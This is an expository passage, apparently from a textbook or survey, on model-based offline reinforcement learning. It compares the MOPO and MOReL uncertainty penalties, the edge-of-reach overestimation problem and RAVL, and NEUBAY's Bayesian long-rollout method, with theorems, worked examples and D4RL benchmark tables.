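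Their main theorem compares the trained policy with every alternative. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along a policy's imagined rollouts, and let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\geq\; \max_\pi \,\{\, J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \,\}$$

The proof is one line. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \geq \tilde{J}(\hat{\pi}) \geq \tilde{J}(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \geq J(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

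The first step is the lower bound, the second holds because $\hat{\pi}$ has the best penalised score, and the last applies the telescoping lemma again. If $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, $\epsilon_u$ should be small because the model learned from that policy's data, so the trained policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. The theorem also allows the policy to visit states and actions outside the data when the gain exceeds the risk.

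The weak point is the assumption about $u$, which has to hold for actions that nobody logged and so cannot be checked against the logs.

### What MOPO computes in practice

Yu and colleagues replace the admissible estimator with one that, as they acknowledge, has no theoretical guarantee. They train seven networks on the logs and keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Given a state and action, each network outputs a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for the next state and the reward together. The penalised reward is

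$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward and $\|\Sigma_i\|_F$ combines network $i$'s predicted standard deviations into one number. The penalty is thus the largest standard deviation that any of the five networks predicts.

Ensemble disagreement instead measures how far apart the networks' means are. If five networks each predicted a different landing place for a dropped mug, all with small standard deviations, disagreement would be large and MOPO's penalty small. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that the D4RL locomotion simulators are deterministic. The predicted standard deviations can't reflect real randomness there, so they are useful only to the extent that they reflect the networks' own errors.

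The policy trains with SAC on imagined rollouts of only one or five steps that start from logged states. At each step the program picks one network at random to supply the next state and reward. The procedure adapts MBPO, an online algorithm that alternates between fitting a model and training a policy. Benechehab and colleagues describe MOPO as a single iteration of MBPO, meaning that the model is fitted once and then frozen while the policy trains.

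With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the theory sets the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ at 99, so an error estimate just above 1% cancels the largest reward the agent could earn. But Yu and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 1 on eight of the twelve D4RL datasets, 5 on two, 2 on one, and 0.5 on one.

These numbers can't be compared directly with 99, because the practical $u$ is a spread in the units of the model's outputs, whereas total variation distance never exceeds 1. Yu and colleagues also give a version of the bound for value functions that change smoothly with the state, where $\lambda$ is $\gamma$ times the maximum rate at which value changes between nearby states. A $\lambda$ of 1 or 5 is more plausible under this version, but nobody knows the rate, so the guarantee still doesn't carry over.

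A small example shows how much depends on the setting. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1.0 for a familiar action, with $u = 0.05$, and 1.6 for an unfamiliar one, with $u = 0.4$, and the two lead to equally good states. The penalised rewards are equal when

$$1.0 - 0.05\lambda = 1.6 - 0.4\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.6}{0.35} \approx 1.71$$

The unfamiliar action scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (1.20 against 0.95) but lower at $\lambda = 5$ (−0.40 against 0.75). Both settings have been used on D4RL. The calculation can't determine which is right, because that depends on the unfamiliar action's true reward.

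For rewards of up to 1.6, the theoretical value of $\lambda$ is about 158, which would make both penalised rewards negative (−6.9 and −61.8). In *Offline Learning for Planning*, Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020) object that if real rewards are always positive and penalised rewards always negative, the bound holds for every policy and can't show which is better. They warn that a policy chosen to maximise the bound may do no better than chance.

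They also notice that the theory gives no reason to keep rollouts short, although short rollouts were necessary in practice. They suspect the theory leaves out a shift in the distribution of states.

Angelotti and colleagues use no separate penalty for errors in a learned reward because they expect those errors to arise in the same thinly sampled regions as errors in the dynamics, where the policy is already penalised. This is plausible for a dropped mug, but they don't test it. Their reasoning would fail where the model predicts the next state well but the reward head scores that state wrongly.

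### MOReL's hard stop

Kidambi and colleagues deal with uncertainty by dividing state-action pairs into known and unknown. Their detector marks a pair $(s,a)$ as known only if it can guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is at most some small $\alpha$. A pair without this guarantee counts as unknown, even if the model is accurate there.

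They then build a "pessimistic MDP", in which known actions work as the model predicts. Any unknown action sends the agent to an extra state named HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives $-\kappa$ at every step. In the theory, $\kappa$ equals $R_{\max}$, the largest absolute value a reward can have. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, entering HALT gives a return of −100, the lowest possible.

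Let $J_p(\pi)$ be a policy's return in the pessimistic MDP. The first theorem in *MOReL* bounds it on both sides:

$$J(\pi) - e - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t_U(\pi)}\big] \;\leq\; J_p(\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi) + e$$

$$e = \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_0, \hat{\rho}_0) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

Here $\rho_0$ and $\hat{\rho}_0$ are the true and estimated distributions of starting states, and $t_U(\pi)$ is the step at which the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. The right-hand inequality limits model exploitation, since no policy can score more than $e$ above its real return. Under the left-hand inequality, a policy that takes an unknown action early may score far below its real return. A policy that never takes one scores at most $e$ below its real return.

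A corollary compares the trained policy $\hat{\pi}$ with the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; \delta + 2e + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t_U(\pi^*)}\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which training falls short of the optimum in the pessimistic MDP. More data shrinks $e$, and more computation shrinks $\delta$. The last term depends on whether the best policy needs actions that the logs don't cover. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, it is about 73 if the best policy first needs an unknown action at step 100, and about 1.3 if it first needs one at step 500.

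**How loose the guarantee is.** Suppose the starting distribution is exactly right and the model is accurate to $\alpha = 0.001$ throughout the known region, which would be remarkable for a neural network. The error term in the theorem is still

$$e = \frac{2 \times 0.99 \times 1}{(0.01)^2} \times 0.001 = 19.8$$

against a maximum return of 100. The corollary doubles it to 39.6. At an $\alpha$ of about 0.005, the corollary allows a shortfall of 200, the whole distance between the best and worst possible returns, so it rules nothing out. MOPO's theorem is no tighter. A $u$ of 0.001 at every step makes $\epsilon_u$ equal to 0.1, and $2 \times 99 \times 0.1$ is also 19.8. In both cases the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is responsible, because the proofs assume that every small error does the greatest harm it could and that errors never cancel.

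Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct an environment that defeats every offline method. It is a corridor with reward only at the far end. The logs show an agent stepping from the first state to the second and back, and an agent collecting rewards at the far end because it started there. They never show how to cross the middle, where a wrong choice loses ground, so a learner that starts at the near end has no way to work out the route. If the best policy spends a share $\epsilon$ of its discounted time on state-action pairs missing from the logs, any policy learned from those logs can lose at least

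$$\frac{R_{\max}}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

The formula applies to small $\epsilon$. Kidambi and colleagues describe MOReL as nearly optimal because its guarantee, with unlimited data, matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.002$, however, no method can guarantee a loss below about 1.1, while MOReL guarantees only a loss below 40.

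In practice, the detector uses ensemble disagreement. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks from different random starting weights and measure the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. They calculate this disagreement for every logged state and action, and set the threshold at the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation. If an imagined rollout exceeds the threshold, it ends with a large negative reward. Otherwise it can continue for 400 or 500 steps, far more than MOPO's five. The reward comes from a known formula, and the state includes the body's velocity because the formula uses it.

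### MOPO's results

Yu and colleagues trained MOPO six times on each of twelve D4RL datasets. They compared it with behaviour cloning, with MBPO fitted once to the logs and given no penalty, and with other methods that use no world model. Of those other methods, BRAC-v, which penalises departures from the behaviour policy, had the best average score. The table averages the scores over the three bodies.

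| Dataset | Cloning | BRAC-v | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 53.0 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| Medium-replay ("mixed") | 20.5 | 15.9 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 37.6 | 24.4 | 43.9 |
| All twelve | 25.1 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 36.7 |

Without a penalty, training in the frozen model was slightly worse on average than copying the logs. MOPO beat MBPO on eleven of the twelve datasets. MOPO did best where the data came from many different policies, and trailed BRAC-v badly on the medium datasets, which each come from a single policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that logs with little variety in their actions make it hard to learn a model that generalises.

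D4RL's locomotion data match its locomotion tasks, so it is a mild test of whether a policy can safely go beyond its data. Yu and colleagues built two harder tasks by relabelling rewards. For halfcheetah-jump, they took all the data recorded while SAC learned to make the two-legged HalfCheetah run, and added to each reward 15 times the body's height above its starting position. The policy had to use recordings of running to learn to jump. For ant-angle, they took recordings of a four-legged body learning to run straight ahead and relabelled them to reward speed in a direction 30 degrees to one side.

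On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO had an average return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 871 for BRAC-v. The best logged episode would have earned 1,809. On ant-angle, MOPO reached 2,531, modestly above the best logged episode (2,312), while MBPO scored only 14. MOPO's networks predicted the new rewards as well as the new states, so both predictions must have stayed useful some way beyond the logged behaviour. However, the added reward was a simple function of height, which is easy to extrapolate.

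The comparison with MBPO is a poor measure of what the penalty contributes. A better one comes from Yu and colleagues' own ablation, in which they removed or changed the penalty and left the rest of MOPO alone. These are raw returns, not D4RL scores:

| Version | HalfCheetah, mixed | Walker2d, mixed | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6406 ± 35 | 1916 ± 611 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
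| Penalty from ensemble disagreement | 6449 ± 115 | 1924 ± 752 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| No penalty | 6409 ± 429 | 1421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |
| MBPO | 5598 ± 1285 | 1022 ± 586 | 2971 ± 1262 | 14 ± 65 |
| Penalty from the true model error | 6984 ± 148 | – | 3819 ± 136 | – |

On the mixed HalfCheetah data, the penalty made no difference to the average return, so all of MOPO's advantage over MBPO there must come from other differences between the two programs. On the relabelled tasks, the penalty was decisive. Without it, the jumping policy averaged −981, though results varied so widely between runs that this average means little. A penalty based on the model's true error, which only a simulator can provide, did somewhat better than MOPO on one task and slightly worse on the other.

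For the relabelled tasks, the imagined rollouts used random actions instead of the policy's own, because this worked better. Yu and colleagues think random actions may explore unfamiliar states more thoroughly. Because the actions were random, the policy had less influence over which of the model's errors entered its training data than it does in ordinary imagined training.

Harder versions of ant-angle show where generalisation stops. An ant running straight ahead moves at 87% of its speed in a direction 30 degrees away, 71% at 45 degrees, 50% at 60 and 0% at 90. MOPO averaged 2,571 at 45 degrees, while the best logged episode earned 3,169. The corresponding scores were 841 and 1,954 at 60 degrees, and −503 and 839 at 90. The penalty only discourages uncertain actions, so it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

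The results were similar on a simulated HIV treatment task, in which the policy sets the doses of two drugs. MOPO averaged 13,485, not far below the best logged episode (15,986), but SAC reached 25,716 when it could keep interacting with the simulator.

### MOReL's results

Kidambi and colleagues ran their main experiments on the three D4RL bodies and the four-legged Ant. For each body, they partly trained a policy and used it to collect five datasets of a million steps each. One dataset came from that policy alone. In each of the other four, 40% of the data came from the policy, 40% from a noisier version of it, and 20% from random actions. They trained five times on every dataset and took the competing methods' scores from earlier work.

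MOReL had the best score in 12 of the 20 settings, while the next best method did in 5. MOReL came first on every Hopper and Ant dataset, on two of the five Walker2d datasets and on none of the HalfCheetah datasets.

The same pattern appears on D4RL, where MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6 (one of MOPO's scores differs slightly between the two papers). MOReL scored higher on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets, averaging 76.5 to MOPO's 30.7, but lower on all four HalfCheetah datasets, averaging 40.3 to MOPO's 48.3. MOReL also had the true reward formula, much longer rollouts and a different algorithm for training the policy, so this comparison doesn't show that a hard stop is generally better than a soft penalty.

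The data mattered as much as the method. On Hopper, MOReL's return was 2,354 with logs from an untrained random policy and 3,642 with logs from the partly trained policy. On Ant, the returns were 1,001 and 3,663. The random policy itself averaged only 20 on Hopper, as Angelotti and colleagues note, so logs of very poor behaviour were still enough to train a much better policy.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in the same kind of learned model without the detector or any other safeguard. These policies did well at first, often matching the model-free methods of the time. After a few hundred policy updates, their real returns on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d fell, while MOReL's kept rising almost steadily. The model did not change, so the later updates must have trained the policy to exploit the model's errors.

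They then varied the detector's threshold on Hopper. A rollout ended when it reached a state the detector flagged as unknown, with no extra negative reward. The threshold is a multiple of the largest disagreement in the logs, and each return is an average over the last 100 of 1,000 updates.

| Threshold | Return in the model | Return in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1315 | 2082 |
| 0.2 | 2480 | 3244 |
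| 0.5 | 3075 | 3360 |
| 1.0 | 3543 | 3596 |
| 5.0 | 3246 | 3028 |
| No detector | 3656 | 2810 |

With strict thresholds, the policy scored lower in the model than in reality, as it should in theory, but it performed poorly. Kidambi and colleagues explain that sudden endings make the training objective uneven and hard to optimise. With no detector, the policy scored highest in the model but 786 points lower in reality than the policy trained at a threshold of 1.0. The best setting let the policy go wherever the networks disagreed no more than they did on the logs.

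As with temperature in the Doom experiment, choosing by the score in the model would have meant picking the wrong row. Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings using rollouts in the real environment. Yu and colleagues tried several combinations of $\lambda$ and rollout length on D4RL and reported the best final results. Benechehab and colleagues acknowledge that current offline algorithms generally get a budget of real trials for evaluation. The penalty greatly reduces how much real interaction a policy needs, but these experiments don't show that it makes real interaction unnecessary.

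### Soft penalty or hard stop

Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to states where the model is less uncertain, whereas a hard stop ends the rollout at the first risky action.

Suppose a familiar routine earns 1 per step, or 100 in total at $\gamma = 0.99$. The model predicts that one unfamiliar action, with $u = 0.4$, would earn 1 immediately and lead to a familiar region that earns 1.5 per step. Without a penalty, the action is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 150 = 149.5$. A soft penalty with $\lambda = 5$ subtracts 2 once, so the policy still takes the action. Under MOReL, the action would lead to HALT, so the policy would stay with its routine. If the model is right, the policy would then miss a gain of almost 50%.

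But the action might really fail four times in ten and earn nothing afterwards, which is consistent with a $u$ of 0.4. Its true return is then $1 + 0.99 \times 0.6 \times 150 = 90.1$, less than the routine's 100, so the soft penalty has let the policy choose the worse action. A single penalty of 2 can't offset a falsely predicted gain of about 50. The $\lambda$ from MOPO's theory would prevent this mistake. With rewards of up to 1.5, it is 148.5, which reduces the action's score to exactly 90.1. The theoretical $\lambda$ is large because one wrong transition can lose all future reward. The much smaller values that work on benchmarks give up that protection to let the policy leave its data.

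Unlike a soft penalty, a hard stop cannot be outweighed by a large predicted reward once uncertainty passes the threshold. But it does not penalise uncertainty below the threshold, so the policy can freely choose the least reliable actions in the known region. The threshold also just divides actions into safe and unsafe, whereas a soft penalty can rank them.

The reward scale matters too. On the locomotion tasks, Kidambi and colleagues found that the size of the penalty for entering unknown states hardly mattered, as long as the reward there wasn't positive. Those tasks reward forward movement at every step, so a policy already loses reward when an episode ends early. In the workshop, where the only reward is 1 for a shelved mug, a policy that rarely succeeds would lose almost nothing by ending its attempts early, so the size of the penalty would probably matter more.

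### Later penalty methods

The 2020 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *MOReL* lists 54.9 for CQL, a model-free method from the same year, well above MOPO's score. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives averages of 66.8 for COMBO and 67.7 for RAMBO on twelve D4RL tasks, and neither method subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward. As He explains, COMBO trains the value function to give lower estimates for imagined states and actions than for logged ones. RAMBO adjusts the world model during policy training, rather than keeping it frozen, so that it predicts worse outcomes for the policy while still fitting the logs.

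*Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the error that matters is in the value function's bootstrapped target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the predicted next state, and that MOPO's penalty bounds this error only loosely. Its method, MOBILE, improves the penalty by calculating the target with each network in the ensemble and penalising it according to how much the results differ.

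This makes the penalty depend on the consequences of the networks' disagreement. If the arm's networks predict different final wrist angles that are all equally good for shelving a mug, their targets agree and the penalty is small. If they disagree about whether the mug ends upright, the penalty is large. In MOPO's terms, MOBILE approximates $\Delta$ itself instead of the worst value $\Delta$ could take. Sun and colleagues report that their estimates were much closer to the true error, and that MOBILE beat earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL and in NeoRL, a second offline benchmark. But the improvement depends on the learned value function. If that function wrongly gives a broken mug the same value as a whole one, disagreement about whether the mug breaks will produce no penalty.

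MOMBO, a 2024 method, also focuses on the target, but it calculates how uncertainty passes through the value network, where earlier methods estimated it from random samples. According to *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the sampling methods need wider margins of error and therefore penalise more than necessary. The paper compares MOMBO with MOPO and MOBILE using the same fixed penalty coefficient, which is closer to real offline conditions than tuning each one in the simulator. Benechehab and colleagues question the ensemble. On D4RL they obtained better policies from a single model whose predicted spread matched its errors well. That model predicts the numbers in the next state one at a time, each conditional on those before it.

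All these refinements assume that the policy fails because of errors in the learned model, but penalty methods can also fail when the true dynamics replace that model.

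## Two challenges to uncertainty penalties: overestimated values and excess caution

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested penalty methods with the real simulator as a perfect world model, and most of the resulting policies failed. A perfect model has no errors to exploit, so they traced the failures to the value function, which keeps changing while the world model and reward head stay frozen. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue that penalties can also stop a policy from ever trying good actions that are missing from the logs.

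### Edge-of-reach states

Methods that follow MOPO keep their imagined rollouts short and rely on the value function for the rest. They usually learn it in the form $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

This update changes the value at $s$ but only reads the value at $s'$. Training can therefore correct a state's value only if the state appears at the start of some transition.

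Suppose a robot arm slides along a rail with numbered positions, and at each step it either stays or moves one position to the right. The logs contain only positions 1 and 2, and imagined rollouts last two steps. A rollout that starts at 2 and keeps moving right produces two transitions, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. Position 3 starts a transition, so training updates its value. But no policy can reach position 4 until the end of a rollout, so 4 never starts one. Sims and colleagues call a state like position 4 edge-of-reach.

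Now suppose that every reward on the rail is 0, so every true value is 0, but the value network happens to output 10 for position 4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, training moves the value of position 3 towards 9.9 and the value of position 2 towards 9.8. The policy learns to head for position 4, and no data ever lower the 10. The error can also grow because one network computes all the values, so raising its outputs for positions 2 and 3 tends to raise its output for 4, which raises the targets again. If the network had output −10 instead, the policy would have avoided position 4, so choosing the highest value turns random errors into overestimates.

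Offline methods without a world model have a similar problem with actions, because they bootstrap from the values of actions missing from the logged data. Imagined rollouts were meant to solve this by letting the policy take those actions in the model. Sims and colleagues argue that the problem returns at the last step of short rollouts, because the rollout ends before the policy can act from the final state.

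### Training with the true dynamics

In their central experiment, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned predictions of next states and rewards with the simulator's own, but kept the rest of the procedure, including the short rollouts from logged states. The penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero because nothing is uncertain, so Sims and colleagues treat one set of runs as a test of every such method. The table shows average D4RL scores over six runs, along with scores for their own method, RAVL.

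| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
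| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE's score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on Hopper's medium-expert data and from 115.2 to 7.7 on Walker2d's. The drop on HalfCheetah was much smaller. One possible reason is that a Hopper or Walker2d episode ends when the body falls over, whereas a HalfCheetah episode always runs to its full length, so a bad policy can keep earning some reward.

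Sims and colleagues also blended the learned and true predictions in varying proportions on Walker2d's medium-expert data. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true predictions, even though they tried five penalty coefficients from 1 to 200. Improving only the world model could therefore lead to a worse policy.

The claim is too broad to include MOReL, whose rollouts can last hundreds of steps. Without its penalty, MOReL would train on long rollouts in the true simulator, which is close to ordinary online learning. The experiment tests penalties combined with rollouts of a few steps, as in MOPO and MOBILE.

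### Exploding values and ordinary rewards

A perfect model is an artificial case, so Sims and colleagues also looked for the same failure in learned models. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, training without a penalty drove the estimated values above ten billion. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant reward is worth 100 times its size, so values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The rewards in the imagined rollouts averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the averages were 4.89 in the model and 5.01 under the true dynamics, and on Hopper's medium-replay data they were 2.37 and 2.44. The errors in the predicted rewards were therefore far too small to explain the inflated values.

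They then built a toy problem to test the cause directly. A point moves around a plane, each action is a displacement, and the model is exact. Rollouts start inside a small square and last 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for the first 25 rounds of training, then began heading toward places the rollouts had not covered. After about 160 rounds, it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

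When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, the policy learned the task, even though they had corrected just 0.4% of the states used in training. This is good causal evidence because the intervention changed only the suspected cause. However, the intervention requires the true values, which nobody has for a realistic task.

Penalties on the model's uncertainty can help even if the value function is the problem. Sims and colleagues explain that the model tends to be most uncertain far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. A penalty there lowers the reward for approaching those states and offsets some of the overestimate. In support, they report correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets between MOPO's penalty and the spread of outputs in a group of value networks. These modest correlations fit the idea that penalties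 work partly by accident, but they don't rule out that penalties also protect against real model errors.

### Penalising values instead of rewards

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the penalty on the reward. It trains $N$ value networks from different random starting weights, and each one learns from the lowest estimate in the group:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', \pi(s'))$$

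On the rail, the networks' outputs converge at positions 1 to 3, where the networks train on the same targets. At position 4 they have no targets, so their outputs remain scattered. The lowest of the ten outputs there is likely to be below the true value, so using it doesn't steer the policy toward that position. Sims and colleagues used ten networks on all but one D4RL dataset and added a term that keeps the networks different.

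RAVL takes both ideas from EDAC, a method without a world model. EDAC applies the minimum to logged transitions, so it gives low values to any action the behaviour policy was unlikely to take. RAVL applies it to imagined transitions, whose actions the current policy chose, so it gives low values to unfamiliar states but not necessarily to unfamiliar actions. This seems to help on HalfCheetah, where RAVL scored 78.7 on the medium data and 74.9 on medium-replay, compared with EDAC's 65.9 and 61.3.

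With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over the twelve D4RL datasets, slightly below MOBILE at 80.0 and slightly above EDAC at 76.0. A retuned MOPO reaches 70.3, nearly double its average in the 2020 paper. RAVL's main advantage is that it still performs well when the model is perfect. Over the nine datasets in the table, it averages 96.0 with the true dynamics, against 38.5 for MOBILE. However, Sims and colleagues retuned RAVL for those runs, for example raising the weight on its diversity term from 1 to 200 on Walker2d's medium-expert data. They couldn't retune MOBILE in the same way, because its penalty was zero whatever its coefficient.

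COMBO had already moved the penalty from rewards to the values of imagined actions. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) groups it with LEQ, a 2025 method that also penalises values. Sims and colleagues object that COMBO's theory assumes infinitely long rollouts and so leaves out the effect of cutting them short. But COMBO's penalty doesn't depend on the model being uncertain and would remain under the true dynamics, so the experiment with MOBILE can't show whether COMBO would fail too.

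Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, so edge-of-reach effects dominate. In other environments, they expect these effects to be mixed with real model errors. Their experiments on V-D4RL suggest this happens in image-based tasks, which are closer than Hopper to the situation of a workshop robot that sees through a camera. The world model in these experiments predicts latents, and RAVL worked better when they also kept a penalty for ensemble disagreement. The combination averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for an offline version of DreamerV2, a small gain given how much the results varied between runs.

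### The case against caution

Ni and colleagues start from the question of what a policy should do when the logs leave several world models plausible. A conservative method prepares for the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} J(\pi, m)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models that fit the logs, and each model $m$ predicts both next states and rewards. A penalty on uncertain actions is a softer version of the same idea. The Bayesian alternative maximises the average return over the models, weighted by how plausible each one is given the logs:

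$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\,[\,J(\pi, m)\,]$$

Ni and colleagues approximate the distribution $P$, called the posterior, with 100 separately trained, equally weighted networks. Their method, NEUBAY, picks one network at random for each imagined rollout and uses it throughout, whereas MOPO picks a new one at every step. The networks stay frozen while the policy trains, because the objective assumes a fixed posterior.

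A policy trained this way receives no label for the network it is in, but it can infer this from what happens. NEUBAY therefore gives the policy a memory of the episode's states, actions and rewards so far. In the real environment, this memory lets the policy adapt to what it observes without changing its weights.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Lever A pays out half the time. The logs contain 1,000 pulls of lever A and none of lever B, and the networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for B as for A. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the policy always pulls A, however good B may be. The Bayesian policy tries B for a while, then settles on whichever lever seems better.

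Suppose an episode has 100 pulls and ten tries are enough to judge lever B. If B pays 30% of the time, those tries lose about 2 of the expected 50 payouts. If B pays 70% of the time, switching to it gains about 20 payouts. Ni and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they varied B's true payout rate between 1% and 99%. The Bayesian policy did slightly worse than the cautious one when B was worse than A, and much better when B was clearly better.

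The example favours their method in two ways. First, no data constrain the predictions for lever B, so their spread comes from the networks' random starting weights. The policy explores B because some networks happen to predict a high payout, and it might not have explored B if they had all predicted a low one. Second, trying a bad lever does little harm, whereas in the robot arm's workshop, a policy that tests whether a mug survives a ten-centimetre drop may break the mug.

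### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

NEUBAY has no penalty, so it controls overestimated values by using much longer rollouts. The value estimate at the end of an $H$-step rollout, which may belong to an edge-of-reach state, counts towards the starting state's target with a weight of $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. On the rail, an error of 10 in the last position's value would shift the starting state's target by 9.5 in a 5-step rollout, but by only 0.06 in a 512-step one.

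The rest of the weight goes to predicted rewards. If rewards are equal at every step, they supply 5% of the target after 5 steps and more than 99% after 512. Long rollouts therefore make the policy depend much less on the value function and much more on the frozen world model and reward predictor being accurate hundreds of steps away from the logged data.

Ni and colleagues tested the argument by shortening the rollouts. With a fixed length of three steps, NEUBAY's score on Hopper's medium-expert data fell from 114.8 to 1.7, and on Walker2d's from 120.7 to 2.2. The score on HalfCheetah's again fell less, from 109.5 to 71.2. Fixed rollouts of 256 steps restored most or all of the performance on all three. The pattern closely matches the true-dynamics experiment, so short rollouts without a penalty are also dangerous with learned models.

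### Keeping long rollouts under control

MOPO keeps its rollouts short because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so errors compound. NEUBAY limits the effect of these errors in two ways.

NEUBAY ends a rollout once ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the logs. MOReL performed best at a similar threshold, but NEUBAY doesn't penalise the policy for crossing it. It uses the value function's estimate for the rewards that would have followed, so the region beyond the threshold can still have a high estimated value.

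The resulting rollouts are long by the standards of the field. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter threshold, stopping rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the logs, most lasted no more than about ten steps, and the average score on D4RL's locomotion data fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

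The other safeguard is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. NEUBAY's networks predict the change in the state, using $k$ normalised features and a matrix of output weights $W$. Normalisation limits the length of the feature vector to $\sqrt{k}$, so the average predicted change in one step is at most $\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$. Over $H$ steps,

$$\|\hat{s}_H - s_0\| \;\leq\; H\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$$

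Without the limit, a slightly extreme state can lead to a more extreme prediction, and so on until the numbers overflow. Ni and colleagues checked this by replaying recorded actions in 18 combinations of training and test data. Without normalisation, the worst errors exploded in 16 combinations and the typical errors in 12, while with it neither exploded in any. The limit keeps predictions within a plausible range, but they can still be wrong.

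### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on four groups of tasks. Two were locomotion tasks, from D4RL and NeoRL. The other two were Adroit, in which a simulated robot manipulates objects such as a pen or a hammer, and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal in a maze.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a world model |
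|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

A conservative method has the best average in every group, but NEUBAY has the best score on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Ni and colleagues sort the datasets by the quality and variety of the logged behaviour. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate variety, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and little variety.

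The workshop's logs would probably fall into this last group, because one hand-written program produced them all. The program shelves mugs reasonably well but almost always in the same way.

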